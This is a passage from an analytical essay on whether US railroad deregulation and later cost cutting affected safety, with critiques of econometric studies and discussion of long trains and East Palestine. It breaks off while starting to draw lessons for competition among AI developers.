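Trains on the small railroads derailed almost four times as often as those on the large ones. However, small railroads do more switching, and many bought track that the previous owner had neglected for years. Their trains move slowly, so few of the derailments kill anyone. Small railroads ran 3.2 percent of train-miles and accounted for 3.8 percent of railroad deaths.

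If small railroads ran 3.2 percent of the miles and had 3.5 times the accident rate of other railroads, they would raise the national rate by about 8 percent, according to the formula used earlier for new trucking firms. But bad branch lines were also dangerous when large railroads owned them, so selling them probably raised the rate by much less.

Savage gives several reasons why inexperience did less harm at the new small railroads than one might fear. Most of their managers and workers had lost jobs at large railroads, so they already knew the business. Lenders looked for experienced managers before financing a purchase. A small railroad also depends on a large one to carry its cars onward, and the large railroad can refuse cars in bad condition. A branch line often has only a few customers, who know the managers personally and can complain to them. A new trucking firm that hauls single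 loads for strangers faces much less of this scrutiny.

### Which kinds of harm declined

Collisions and derailments do a lot of damage but kill few people. In 1996 they killed 32 of the 1,039 people who died on American railroads. Trespassing and accidents at grade crossings, where a road crosses the track at the same level, accounted for 92 percent of deaths. The table uses Savage's figures to compare changes before and after 1980.

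| Death rate | 1970 | 1980 | 1996 | Change 1970–80 | Change 1980–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, per billion hours worked | 130 | 96 | 65 | −26 percent | −32 percent |
| People at crossings, per million road vehicles | 13.7 | 5.3 | 2.4 | −61 percent | −55 percent |
| People at crossings, per billion train-miles | 1,769 | 1,159 | 726 | −34 percent | −37 percent |
| Trespassers, per million US residents | 2.52 | 2.01 | 1.77 | −20 percent | −12 percent |
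| Trespassers, per billion train-miles | 616 | 637 | 702 | +3 percent | +10 percent |

Deaths at crossings fell about as much in the ten years before 1980 as in the sixteen years after. The most likely reason is public spending on crossings. From 1973, the federal government paid 90 percent of the cost of improvements such as flashing lights and gates at public crossings. In 1996, about 7.5 motorists died for every billion vehicles that used crossings with only signs, compared with 1.7 at crossings with lights, gates or other devices that warn of an approaching train. The Staggers Act may have helped a little by making it easier for railroads to close lines, which also closed the crossings on them, but better track does little to prevent collisions when drivers go around lowered gates.

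The law had even less to do with trespasser deaths. Most trespassers are adult men who have been drinking, and trains hit them while they walk, sit or lie on the track. Trespasser deaths per train-mile were higher in 1996 than in 1980.

Employee injuries are a more interesting case. Savage (2004), in *Trends in Transportation Employee Injuries Since Economic Deregulation*, divided the injury rate in each transportation industry by the rate in manufacturing, which helps to remove the effects of booms and recessions. He then estimated

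log(ratio this year / ratio last year) = β₁ + β₂ × D + error

where D is 0 before deregulation and 1 afterward. β₁ is the yearly trend before deregulation, and β₁ + β₂ is the trend after it.

For railroads, β₁ was 0.094, so injuries rose about 10 percent a year relative to manufacturing between 1973 and 1980. β₂ was negative and larger in size, so the ratio of railroad to manufacturing injuries then began to fall. Trucking had no significant trend in either period. The data include only seven yearly changes before 1981, but the reversal is obvious even without a regression.

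About 85 percent of railroad injuries don't involve a moving train, so more track repairs can't be the main direct cause of the decline in injuries. Many injuries happen when people slip, fall or strain themselves during maintenance. Less switching should have helped, since coupling cars and climbing on and off them cause many injuries. Railroads also cut nearly half their jobs in eight years, which may also have helped. Savage notes that when an industry contracts, employers tend to let the least skilled and most accident-prone workers go first.

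Employee deaths followed a different pattern from injuries. The death rate began to fall in 1973, seven years before the Staggers Act, so the law can at most have helped an existing decline continue.

The Staggers Act could plausibly have had its largest effect on train accidents, a smaller effect on employee injuries and deaths, and very little effect on casualties at crossings and among trespassers. According to the FRA, the train accident rate has fallen 68 percent since the law passed, but these accidents cause only a small share of railroad deaths.

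### Opposite effects on profits

The trucking law exposed protected firms to price competition, while the railroad law gave railroads a way to recover from what *The Staggers Act at 35* (Schmalensee and Wilson, 2016) calls "financial ruin". Trucking remained more profitable, however. GAO found that average returns on investment in trucking and gas pipelines ranged from 8 to 17 percent between 1980 and 1988, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 percent for railroads. The trucking figures exclude firms that had less than $1 million in revenue or filed incomplete reports, so they probably miss many of the weakest firms.

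The share of an industry that is close to losing money may matter more for safety than the industry's average profits. GAO's study found high accident rates among trucking firms that were barely breaking even or losing money, and Golbe found something similar for railroads. Before 1980 a large part of the railroad industry was in that position, so a modest increase in profits could improve safety on much of the network. In trucking, competition pushed some firms toward losses, but financially sound firms still carried most of the freight. This would explain why the effect of finances on accidents is easy to see in national figures for railroads but hard to see in those for trucks.

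Railroads also bear more of the cost of their own accidents. Savage estimates that collisions and derailments cost $415 million a year in the mid-1990s.

| Who suffers the harm | Share of the cost |
|---|---|
| The railroad, through damage to its property | 42 percent |
| Customers | 26 percent |
| Employees | 22 percent |
| Bystanders | 8 percent |
| Trespassers | 2 percent |

A railroad pays for its own damage in an accident and usually has to compensate customers, employees and bystanders for much of theirs. This gives a railroad that can afford new track a strong financial reason to buy it. Trucking firms bore only 41 percent of the cost of their crashes, according to the estimate Pritchard cited, so a firm with the same amount to spend has less reason to spend it on safety.

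### Did railroads become safer under competition?

Railroads became safer after 1980 while their industry became less competitive in some ways. According to the Cato Institute, the number of Class I railroads fell from 39 in 1980 to 17 in 1987, and the share of the four largest rose from 35 to 55 percent. No large new railroad entered the business.

Railroads competed more on price once confidential contracts replaced shared rate-setting, and they also had to compete with cheaper trucking. The FRA cites Carl Martland's estimate that competition forced railroads to pass about 80 percent of their savings from higher productivity on to shippers. Winston also considers competition among the remaining railroads intense.

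The rail case is good evidence against the claim that price competition always makes an industry less safe. But railroad profits rose, so it is weak evidence about competition that reduces profits, which is what critics of trucking deregulation feared. Decades of regulation had left the railroads with unprofitable lines and more workers than they needed. By cutting both, they could lower prices and still have more money for track. An industry that is already efficient when competition begins can't offset lower prices this way.

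The Staggers Act increased price competition and let railroads close lines and cut jobs, all at once and across the whole country. No group of railroads faced the stronger competition without also being able to make these cuts. Such a group would provide a better test, because if its track had stayed in good condition, that would suggest that competition itself does little harm.

Higher profits and fewer rivals did not always protect safety. In the mid-1990s, the Union Pacific railroad bought two others and grew by 80 percent. To recover some of the cost and show shareholders that the purchases had paid off, it cut dispatchers and supervisors, among other savings. Delays and accidents soon increased, and customers and the government demanded that the company fix the problem. Savage considers it fortunate that the damage was so visible. If the company had saved money by putting off track repairs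 instead, customers might not have noticed for years.

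## How much of the rail improvement was due to deregulation

The Staggers Act could plausibly have made railroads safer by providing more money for track and reducing switching, but several other things changed at about the same time. Savage (1999), in *Railroad Safety and Public Policy*, describes an impasse between the FRA, which credited its own safety rules for the fall in accidents, and the industry, which credited deregulation. He thought the two effects were impossible to separate statistically, because track spending and federal inspections rose together while risky switching declined.

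### Other possible causes

Congress gave the FRA power to regulate track safety in 1970, a decade before the Staggers Act, but the agency took some years to hire enough inspectors. According to Savage, the amount of track they inspected began to rise sharply after 1978, just as accidents caused by bad track began to fall. The rise in inspections fits the start of the improvement better than the Staggers Act does. It doesn't prove that inspections caused the improvement, since the government may have hired more inspectors because accidents had become so common.

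Savage attributes the industry's new prosperity to both the Staggers Act and the public subsidies that Conrail began receiving in 1976, but Conrail was only one railroad. Economic deregulation also began, in a small way, before 1980. The Railroad Revitalization and Regulatory Reform Act of 1976 (the 4R Act) let the ICC free some goods from price control and made it easier to close unprofitable lines.

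Technology improved gradually. Savage mentions better roller bearings and more reliable locomotives. Such improvements could explain a long, slow decline in accidents, but not why accidents rose until 1978 or 1979 and then fell. Accident rates had also fallen for most of the century before the 1960s, so part of the later improvement may have been a return to that trend after two bad decades.

### Ellig and McLaughlin's estimate

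*The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety* (Ellig and McLaughlin, 2016) tried to separate the effects of economic deregulation from those of safety rules. It attributed about 89 percent of the fall in the accident rate between 1978 and 2013 to the Staggers Act. Ellig and McLaughlin both worked at the pro-deregulation Mercatus Center. *The Railway Safety Act Targets the Wrong Margin*, an essay on a current rail safety bill, still cites their finding.

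They measured regulation by counting words. Their database, RegData, searches the yearly compilation of federal rules for "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required". Software then estimates how likely each part of the rules is to concern railroads, because the ICC also regulated trucks. The index for an agency in a given year is

index = P₁r₁ + P₂r₂ + … + Pₙrₙ

where r is the number of restrictive words in each part and P is the probability that the part concerns railroads. A part with 200 such words and a 90 percent probability adds 180 points. By this measure, the FRA's safety regulation more than quadrupled between 1975 and 2013.

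Ellig and McLaughlin studied seven Class I railroads and Conrail, and combined each railroad's figures with those of the companies it later absorbed. The word counts start in 1975, but the accident analysis starts in 1978. Their model is

accident rate = railroad's usual level + b₀S + b₁S/y + b₂F + b₃(F × S) + b₄E + b₅(E × S) + d × t + controls + error

The accident rate is the number of accidents per hundred million train-miles. S is 0 through 1980 and 1 afterward, y is the number of years since the Staggers Act, and t is a yearly trend. F and E are the indexes of safety and economic regulation two years earlier. The terms that multiply F and E by S allow rules to have different effects before and after the law. The controls include economic growth and recessions. Some versions also include mergers, or let each railroad have its own trend and response to the law.

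Before deregulation in 1980, more safety regulation was associated with fewer accidents, and more economic regulation with more accidents. Afterward, both associations were close to zero. Ellig and McLaughlin concluded that deregulation had restored the railroads' financial incentive to operate safely, so new safety rules did little to reduce accidents further.

Railroad accidents fell from just over 11,000 in 1978 to 1,867 in 2013, and the accident rate fell by about 84 percent, from 2,292 to 358 per 100 million train-miles. These figures imply that trains traveled about 480 million miles in 1978 and 520 million in 2013, an increase of less than 10 percent. The paper must therefore be right that ton-miles doubled, and the Mercatus Center's summary wrong that the miles railroads traveled did. Railroads moved twice as much freight mainly by loading more onto each train, and accidents per ton-mile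 fell by about 92 percent.

### What a word count measures

A count of restrictive words gives a trivial rule the same weight as an expensive one. In 1980 the FRA tightened its rule on wheel discoloration, which it took as a sign of heat damage. Railroads had to replace a wheel with more than four inches of discoloration on one side, rather than about eight inches on both. Savage estimates that the change cost $100 million a year, but it would hardly affect a word count. Tests later found no connection between discoloration and heat damage. In 1995 the FRA agreed to stop enforcing the rule but left it on the books, so a word count would still include it.

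The index also leaves out enforcement, so it misses the surge in track inspections after 1978. It measures economic deregulation poorly too. The ICC's index did not fall substantially until 1986 and 1987, long after railroads were free to sign contracts and set most of their rates. Ellig and McLaughlin included S as well because they recognized this problem.

But S only separates the years through 1980 from the years after, so it also captures the effects of any other lasting change from around that time, including the extra inspectors and the money spent on Conrail. When the model includes a separate effect for each of the eight railroads, Conrail has the second-largest response to the Staggers Act. Some of the estimated effect of the law may therefore come from track that taxpayers paid to rebuild.

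*The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) reports that Clarke and Loeb used data from 1976 to 1992 and linked deregulation to fewer deaths among employees and passengers, people at crossings, and trespassers. Better track can do little to protect trespassers, so a deregulation variable that appears to reduce their deaths probably reflects the effect of something else.

### Only three years before the law

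Ellig and McLaughlin had 274 observations, but the law and the two indexes were the same for every railroad in any given year, so the eight railroads' accident rates in 1979 provide only one observation of national regulation. Only three of the 36 years, 1978 to 1980, came before the law took effect.

The model uses those three years to estimate three coefficients: the level of accidents before the law, and the effects of safety rules and of economic rules in that period. Three coefficients can fit any three yearly averages perfectly, just as a straight line can pass through any two points. The finding that safety rules worked before 1980 but not afterward therefore has very little support, even though the coefficients are statistically significant.

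This also undermines the estimate for the Staggers Act. In the model, the law's full effect is

b₀ + b₁/y + b₃F + b₅E

In a footnote, Ellig and McLaughlin calculate only the first two terms, which give 1,873 − 1,139 × 0.03, or about 1,839 fewer accidents per hundred million train-miles in 2013. Leaving out the other terms gives the effect the law would have in a country with no railroad regulations at all. At the average values of the indexes, the missing terms add

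1.13 × 3,775 − 0.43 × 3,224 ≈ 2,879

accidents. The complete formula then implies that the Staggers Act *raised* the accident rate by about 1,040.

That result is not believable either, because it applies a relationship from the late 1970s to decades with far more safety rules. Before the law, each extra point on the safety index was associated with about one fewer accident. The index later rose by more than 6,000 points, so the same relationship would have reduced an accident rate of 2,292 to far below zero.

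The table compares estimates based on the paper's own figures.

| Version of the model | Effect of the Staggers Act on the 2013 accident rate | Share of the fall since 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Law and a straight-line trend, no word counts | −1,147 | 59 percent |
| Word counts added, with the last two terms left out | −1,839 | 95 percent |
| Separate effects for each railroad | Varies by railroad | 89 percent |
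| Word counts added, all terms included at average values | +1,040 | Below zero |

The simplest version of the model is the most believable, but its estimate of 59 percent is probably still too high because it assumes a straight-line trend. If the accident rate had fallen by about 5.2 percent every year, from 2,292 in 1978 to 358 in 2013, with no special change in 1980, the simple model would still produce a "Staggers effect" of about 530 accidents, or 27 percent of the fall. A steady percentage decline removes the most accidents in its early years, and the model attributes part of that early drop to the law. However, Ellig and McLaughlin tried curved trends in a fuller version of the model and found that the extra terms were not statistically significant.

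They also compared only the three years before the law with the three years after, which should reduce the influence of slow changes. They describe the result as similar, but their printed coefficients imply that accidents were slightly less frequent in 1981 than before the law and more frequent in 1982 and 1983. The signs may be misprinted, since accidents fell in those years.

### Did the federal safety rules work?

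The FRA defended its role by arguing that profits alone don't repair track. It told Congress in 1995 that after deregulation railroads "simply had the money" to respond better to its prompting. It said its contribution was obvious, but conceded that nobody could prove how much of the improvement was due to the rules and how much to investment.

The neglected track of the 1960s supports part of this argument. Savage accepts that the government should watch for such behavior, but he objects to how the FRA did so.

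Inspectors looked for individual defects and paid little attention to how a railroad planned its maintenance. Managers complained that crews had to follow inspectors around replacing missing spikes instead of doing scheduled repairs. Fines were small, took up to two years to arrive and rarely reached senior managers, according to a 1982 GAO report that Savage cites. When FRA inspectors checked 16,088 freight cars in five states in 1994, they found defects in 10.4 percent. Most of the defective cars had problems with equipment such as handholds and steps, which have little to do with derailments.

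Savage also found that by the mid-1990s, inspectors were checking equipment barely more often per train-mile than in 1981, yet accidents caused by defective equipment had fallen by two-thirds. Inspections of operating practices had quadrupled, but accidents caused by human error had fallen by only half, roughly in line with the decline in switching.

He concluded that most rules written since 1970 were of questionable value, unlike some much older ones. For example, injuries to workers in switching fell by three-quarters after an 1893 law required automatic couplers. He was less certain about the track rules, because track inspections and investment had risen together.

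Savage's criticism of the equipment and operating rules is fairly persuasive, but his comparisons can't rule out that the rules had some benefit. Railroads may have fixed defects because they expected an inspection, and that benefit could continue when the number of inspections stayed the same. The railroads' trade association also had some influence on his book, since its economist Dennis first prompted him to write it. The Department of Transportation paid for part of the research.

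The money from deregulation and the safety rules may also have worked best together, in which case there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose that bad track causes 100 accidents a year. Rules alone would prevent 10, because poor railroads can't afford to comply. Money alone would prevent 30, because some railroads would spend it on other things. Together they would prevent 60. Deregulation then accounts for 50 of those 60 accidents (83 percent) if it is added after the rules, but 30 (50 percent) if it comes first.

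### The British comparison

Britain offers a better way to test a reform, because its railways had decades of consistent accident records beforehand. From April 1994, the government split British Rail, the state-owned operator, into about 100 organizations and privatized them. Critics feared that divided responsibility and inexperienced operators would cause accidents. In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (2007), Andrew Evans estimated the trend in accidents from 1967 to 1993 and extended it to 2003:

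expected accidents = train-kilometers × a × e^(βt)

Here, a sets the starting level and β is the yearly rate of change. This trend falls by a constant percentage each year, which avoids the problem with a straight line. Evans later applied the same method to Japan, which privatized its national railway in 1987. His 2013 review gives these results.

| Type of accident | Yearly trend before privatization | Expected afterward | Actual |
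|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: fatal collisions, derailments and overruns | −5.0 percent | 10.8 | 9 |
| Britain: other fatal accidents, such as trains hitting people | −3.6 percent | 319 | 209 |
| Japan: all train accidents | −5.0 percent | 452 | 331 |

Evans considered the results strong evidence that privatization had not made safety worse, though he did not claim that it had improved safety. His reading is fair for the second row, where the gap is about four times its standard error. The first row is much less informative because its difference of 1.8 accidents has a standard error of 5, so the data are compatible with anything from about 12 fewer accidents than expected to 8 more.

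Accident counts also don't measure severity. A collision at Ladbroke Grove in 1999 killed 31 people, and total deaths in train accidents after privatization were higher than expected. A derailment at Hatfield in 2000 raised doubts about the condition of the track. *Are Britain's railways costing too much?* (Smith, 2004) says the derailment led to a reappraisal of how much maintenance and renewal the network needed.

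Evans's test would not work for the Staggers Act, because consistent American accident data begin only in 1975, when accidents were increasing. If the rate of accidents from bad track had kept rising as fast as it did between 1975 and 1978, it would have been about 5.5 times as high in 1988 as in 1978, and almost any policy would look successful by comparison.

### How much credit the Staggers Act can get

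The foreign figures still give some idea of how quickly railroads become safer without deregulation. British Rail's rate of fatal train accidents fell by 5 percent a year while the government owned it. *How the Railway Safety Act Risks Derailing Innovation* (Stout 2026) reports that the US train accident rate has fallen by more than 38 percent over the past two decades, or about 2.4 percent a year. Stout's institute receives some industry funding.

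The American rate of collisions and derailments fell 75 percent between 1979 and 1996, which means it halved twice in 17 years. The table shows how much of that decline would have happened without deregulation at each of these background rates.

| Assumed background improvement | Halvings in 17 years | Share of the decline left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 percent a year, as in the recent US record | 0.6 | About 70 percent |
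| 5 percent a year, as at British Rail | 1.2 | About 40 percent |

The remaining 40 to 70 percent is the combined effect of everything particular to American railroads in those years, including the Staggers Act, the extra inspectors and Conrail's subsidies. The range is rough because the British figure covers only fatal accidents on a mostly passenger railway. Deregulation may also have paid for some of the recent American improvement, in which case 2.4 percent is too high a background rate.

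It is reasonable to credit the Staggers Act with a substantial share of the decline in train accidents, since it helped railroads invest in track and reduce switching. But the evidence does not support a figure as high as 89 percent, and no specific share can be assigned with confidence.

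## Profit pressure on railroads: longer trains and fewer workers

Railroads neglected their track in the 1970s because they were short of money, but the largest railroads no longer are. According to GAO's *Freight Rail* (2022), the average operating ratio of the Class I railroads (operating expenses as a share of revenue) fell from just under 88 percent in 1990 to 73 percent in 2011 and 62 percent in 2021, which left an operating profit of 38 cents per dollar of revenue.

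Profitable railroads did not necessarily become as safe as they could be. As in the spending model for trucking firms, even a rich company stops spending more on safety once the next measure would cost the company more than it would save. Some railroads have also set a target operating ratio of 60 percent, which gives managers a reason to keep cutting costs however profitable the company is.

### Precision scheduled railroading

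Railroads have done most of their recent cost cutting under the name precision scheduled railroading (PSR), a strategy credited to the railroad executive E. Hunter Harrison. Railroads define PSR differently, but in general they run trains on fixed schedules instead of waiting for enough loaded cars, and try to move the same freight with fewer trains, workers and locomotives. Canadian National started in 1998, and five other Class I railroads followed between 2012 and 2019. BNSF is the only Class I railroad that does not report using PSR.

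The Class I railroads had nearly 159,000 workers in 2011 and just under 115,000 in 2021, a drop of 28 percent. Freight ton-miles fell by 11 percent, so workers per ton-mile fell by about 19 percent. The deepest cut, nearly 40 percent, was among workers who maintain locomotives and cars. Trains got longer at the same time. At one railroad, the share of trains over 10,000 feet long rose from less than 3 percent in 2017 to more than 25 percent in 2021.

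Each of these changes could affect safety in both directions.

| Change | How it could reduce risk | How it could increase risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, longer trains | Fewer trains that can derail or hit a car at a crossing | Stronger forces between cars, slower braking, more cars in each derailment |
| Fewer mechanics | New technology may find some defects | Conductors with less training check the cars, often in a hurry |
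| Fewer workers overall | Fewer people exposed to injury | Longer hours, fatigue and shorter training |
| Fewer yards | Less switching | Pressure to move trains out quickly and repair them later |

The effect on switching could be large, since switching causes far more accidents per mile than other train movements. However, a union representative told GAO that one railroad had cut classroom training for new engineers and conductors from 18 weeks to 6.

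### GAO's review

Railroad managers told GAO that these changes had improved safety or had no effect on it, although one company acknowledged that it had more derailments when it first adopted PSR. Unions and inspectors described missed defects and postponed repairs. The FRA assessed 60 percent more hours-of-service violations in 2021 than in 2011, but it had also received more complaints, which lead to investigations.

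The FRA found no statistically significant link between the dates when railroads adopted PSR and their accident rates, and it called the data inconclusive. It was unlikely to detect a slow decline in maintenance, because neglect can be barely visible after a year but serious after ten, as the earlier example of worn ties showed. Norfolk Southern formally adopted PSR in 2019, so GAO's data covered only about two years afterward, and the pandemic disrupted both.

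BNSF is also an imperfect comparison. It cut its workforce by only 9 percent, compared with 39 percent at CSX and Norfolk Southern, but it ran longer trains, as they did.

### Why long mixed trains are hard to handle

Length matters most for manifest trains, which are made up of many kinds of cars. When the front of a train brakes before the back, the rear cars push forward and can force a light car off the rails. When locomotives pull hard around a curve, the train tends to straighten and can drag a car off the rails toward the inside of the curve. Crews can reduce these forces by placing heavy and empty cars carefully and by spreading locomotives through the train. This is harder on longer trains, which have more cars to arrange and may be climbing one hill while descending another.

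The National Academies' *Long Freight Trains* (2024) cites research in which manifest trains had 40 percent more main-line derailments per ton-mile than loaded unit trains. Derailments from human error were more than four times as common on manifest trains, while those from bad track or equipment were about equally common on both, which suggests that handling is the main problem.

The National Academies counted derailments caused by poor handling or arrangement of cars at the four largest railroads. The rate rose from about 4 per trillion gross ton-miles in 2016 to about 18 in 2020, then fell to about 14 in 2021. The average long-distance train, excluding unit trains, grew from about 72 cars to 89 between 2020 and 2021, so the derailment rate did not closely follow train length from year to year.

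For a formal test, the National Academies plotted each railroad's yearly rate against its average train size and fitted a line to the 72 points. They reported that the chance of there being no positive relationship was much less than 1 percent. But the published equation has the form

derailment rate = b × cars per train

with no constant term, and the published p-value matches a line of that kind. Such a line has to pass through zero. Because derailment rates and train sizes are never negative, b comes out positive even if longer trains are no more likely to derail. A railroad with the same derailment rate at every train length would also appear to show a strong relationship. The test is therefore uninformative, although the rise after 2018 still needs an explanation.

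The National Academies had asked the railroads for more detailed records of train type and length, but the railroads insisted on heavily aggregating the data and on approving the methods of analysis in advance, which ruled out a better study. The railroads' trade association replied that the report "has several shortcomings", according to Vantuono in *TRB Releases Long-Train 'Consensus Study'*.

### Do longer trains cause more derailments in total?

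Railroads argue that longer trains mean fewer trains, and so fewer chances to derail. Schafer and Barkan (2008), in *Relationship between train length and accident causes and rates*, gave this argument a theoretical basis:

accidents = a × car-miles + b × train-miles

Some causes of train accidents, such as broken wheels, depend on how many cars travel, while others, such as a crew missing a signal, depend on how many trains run. If 80 percent of accidents come from the first kind of cause, moving the same cars in trains twice as long would leave those accidents unchanged and halve the rest, so total accidents would fall by 10 percent. Longer trains would cause more accidents only if length made each car more dangerous, which stronger forces between cars might do.

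Whether longer trains derail more often is difficult to test because nobody publishes the lengths of trains that arrive safely. *The Relationship between Freight Train Length and the Risk of Derailment* (Madsen, Dillon and colleagues) instead estimates the mix of train lengths from collisions at crossings where a driver tried to beat the train. Drivers can rarely see how long a train is, so the trains in these collisions should be a fairly random sample of all trains. If 150-car trains make up 10 percent of that sample but 20 percent of derailed trains, they derail more often than their share of all trains would predict.

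Madsen and colleagues compared roughly 1,100 main-line derailments between 2013 and 2022 with roughly 1,600 such collisions in the same counties and years. They controlled for track quality, signals, the railroad and other factors, and found that

odds of derailment ∝ (number of cars)^1.15

A 100-car train therefore has 2^1.15, or about 2.22, times the odds of a 50-car train. Moving the same freight takes half as many trains, so the total risk is 2.22 / 2 = 1.11 times as high, or 11 percent higher. For 200-car trains, the paper gives an increase of 24 percent.

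The railroads' argument fails only if the exponent is above 1. The estimate of 1.15 has a standard error of 0.10, so the 95 percent range is about 0.95 to 1.35. For 100-car trains, that means between 3 percent fewer derailments and 27 percent more. The paper reports a range of 10 to 12 percent more, which is far too narrow given the standard error. Its best estimate is still that longer trains cause somewhat more derailments, but the data are also compatible with no difference.

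The method could bias the estimated effect of train length in either direction. If drivers take more risks to avoid waiting for a long train, the estimate is too low. Madsen and colleagues could not account for whether trains were loaded. Loaded trains derail more, so the estimate would be too high if long trains are more often loaded.

Their method also implies that longer trains would prevent some collisions, which favors the railroads. It assumes that a passing train has the same chance of a beat-the-train collision whatever its length, so running half as many trains would halve these collisions. Before matching by county and year, the data contained 2,906 derailments and 8,092 such collisions. If all those trains had had 50 cars, doubling their length would have added about 320 derailments over the ten years and prevented about 4,000 collisions. Crossing accidents kill far more people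 than derailments do, so longer trains might save lives overall.

Long trains pose two risks that could offset that gain. They tend to derail more cars at once, which makes a chemical release more likely, and they can block crossings for longer. Community leaders told the National Academies about delayed emergency crews and students who made their way through stopped trains, but no national data show whether longer trains have made such problems more common.

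### Accident rates through 2025

AAR (2026), the railroad trade association, reports that the train accident rate fell 14 percent in 2025 and was about 40 percent lower than in 2005. It also gives changes for main lines. The table shows these percentages as an index, assuming they all refer to accidents per train-mile. The yard figures are estimates that assume main lines had 40 percent of accidents in 2005, in line with Savage's figures for the 1990s.

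| Accidents per train-mile (2005 = 100) | 2005 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All train accidents | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| Main lines, all railroads | 100 | 65 | 63 |
| Main lines, Class I railroads | 100 | 60 | 56 |
| Yards and other track (estimated) | 100 | 73 | 58 |

Between 2005 and 2024, as the railroads became richer, the overall accident rate fell by only about 1.9 percent a year, compared with roughly 5 percent a year for large railroads between 1978 and 2013. A quarter of the total improvement since 2005 came in 2025. Almost all of that year's improvement occurred away from the main lines, and it may not last.

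Longer trains make this comparison somewhat unfair to the railroads. The average long-distance train, excluding unit trains, grew from about 60 cars in 2005 to 77 in 2022. Trains that much longer can carry the same freight in 22 percent fewer train-miles, so the accident rate per train-mile would rise 28 percent even if the number of accidents stayed the same. Accidents per ton of freight have probably fallen faster than the table suggests.

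These figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse in safety under PSR, but better detectors or track could have hidden any harm it caused.

### East Palestine

On February 3, 2023, 38 cars of a 151-car Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. More than 2,000 residents had to leave their homes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a wheel bearing had overheated and failed.

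The train had passed three trackside detectors that measure bearing temperatures. At the second, in Salem, a camera recorded fire under the car, but the detector measured only 103 degrees Fahrenheit above the outside temperature, according to Salem News' *NTSB draft report concludes hot wheel bearing caused derailment, vent-and-burn unnecessary* (2024). That reading triggered a non-critical alert to an analyst in a remote office. Norfolk Southern's threshold for stopping a train to inspect a hot bearing was 170 degrees above the outside temperature, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. The next detector was about 20 miles farther on, in East Palestine, and the NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* says the crew received no warning before reaching it.

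The federal government did not require these detectors or regulate their alarm temperatures (Roll Call, *NTSB says bad sensor, poor response worsened East Palestine wreck*, 2024). Each railroad chose its own alarm temperatures.

In the days after the derailment, responders blew open five tank cars of vinyl chloride and burned the contents. They feared the chemical was polymerizing, which can build up heat and pressure until a tank explodes. Experts from OxyVinyls, which made the vinyl chloride, had advised that it was not polymerizing. The NTSB criticized Norfolk Southern for ignoring them and concluded that the burn had been unnecessary.

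The derailment is weak evidence against long trains, because the same bearing could have failed on a short one. It better illustrates the incentives railroads face. A railroad pays for every extra detector and every train it stops for a false alarm, while people beside the track bear part of the harm when a failing bearing goes undetected. High profits give a railroad the money to install more detectors, but it still has less incentive to do so than if it bore all the harm.

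### The Railway Safety Act

After the derailment, Senator Sherrod Brown introduced a Railway Safety Act that would have required rules on train length, among other things. Congress did not pass it, and debate resumed over the Railway Safety Act of 2026.

Investigators found gaps in the existing rules, which is part of the case for new ones. The NTSB recommended federal standards for bearing detectors and for how railroads respond to their warnings. Railroads must have programs to reduce risk, but the National Academies found that the rule requiring these programs does not require railroads to analyze every major change they plan, such as running longer trains. They recommended that the FRA close this gap.

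A coalition of free-market groups wrote a letter against the bill, according to Progressive Railroading's *Free market coalition authors letter against Railway Safety Act*. Some critics rely on Ellig and McLaughlin's finding that deregulation did far more for safety than rules did. The Competitive Enterprise Institute warns that higher costs would push freight onto trucks, which are more dangerous. That objection is serious for expensive requirements but much weaker for a cheap rule, such as a common alarm temperature. The industry also points out that accidents have fallen while trains have grown longer. Madsen and colleagues note that this trend does not show that length is harmless, since other things may have improved at the same time.

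The Railway Safety Act became less likely to pass in July 2026. Shelley Moore Capito, chair of the Senate's Environment and Public Works Committee, was leaning against attaching a rail safety measure to an extension of the surface transportation law (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*). By early September, Congress had extended that law to allow more time to negotiate a long-term bill (Jeans-Gail, 2026, *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*). The Railway Safety Act had not become law by then.

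### The Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern merger

Union Pacific wants to buy Norfolk Southern for $85 billion to create the first railroad to cross the whole country, with 50,000 miles of track (Trimble, 2026, *Union Pacific CEO makes case for $85B Norfolk Southern merger amid pushback*). Workers, customers and rival railroads oppose the deal (Baratta, 2026, *Regulators Finally Poised to Review America's Biggest Rail Merger*). In September 2026 the Surface Transportation Board, which inherited the ICC's power over rail mergers, unanimously refused to dismiss the application. It has also begun an environmental review (Progressive Railroading, *STB begins environmental review of UP-NS merger*).

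The merger could make some operations safer. Cars that now pass from one company to the other could stay on the same train, which would reduce switching. Norfolk Southern had 11 of the 16 highest yearly rates in the National Academies' count of train-handling derailments, so it might benefit from another company's rules for arranging trains.

After the merger, Union Pacific might cut costs to recover the purchase price, as it did after its mergers in the 1990s, when delays and accidents increased. Staffing has therefore become part of the debate over the merger. The board ordered the companies to publish their data on the merger's effects on employees, according to Progressive Railroading's *STB orders UP-NS make employee impact data public*. Union Pacific (2026) has announced a "jobs-for-life" agreement with SMART-MD, a union of mechanical workers.

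Such a promise should reassure current employees, but a railroad can still shrink its workforce by not replacing people who retire or quit. If too few mechanics inspect the cars, it makes little difference to safety whether the others were laid off or left on their own.

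## What the two cases can say about competition among AI developers

Trucking firms and railroads compete to move freight cheaply and on time. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also compete to be first. A developer that spends months testing a model, or moves researchers from building models to making them safe, may lose customers and investors to a rival that does neither. This could lead to a race to the bottom, in which every developer cuts back on safety work because the others might, and all end up less careful than any of them would like.

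Some people in the industry describe this pressure. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that a commercial race to the bottom could make serious harm from AI more likely. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him but points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that senior employees of several leading developers had signed a statement in July about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

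No published study seems to compare AI developers with deregulated truckers or railroads. Economists have built models of the AI race, but these contain no accident data. Any lesson from freight is therefore an inference that depends on how much the industries have in common.

### How more firms could mean less safety

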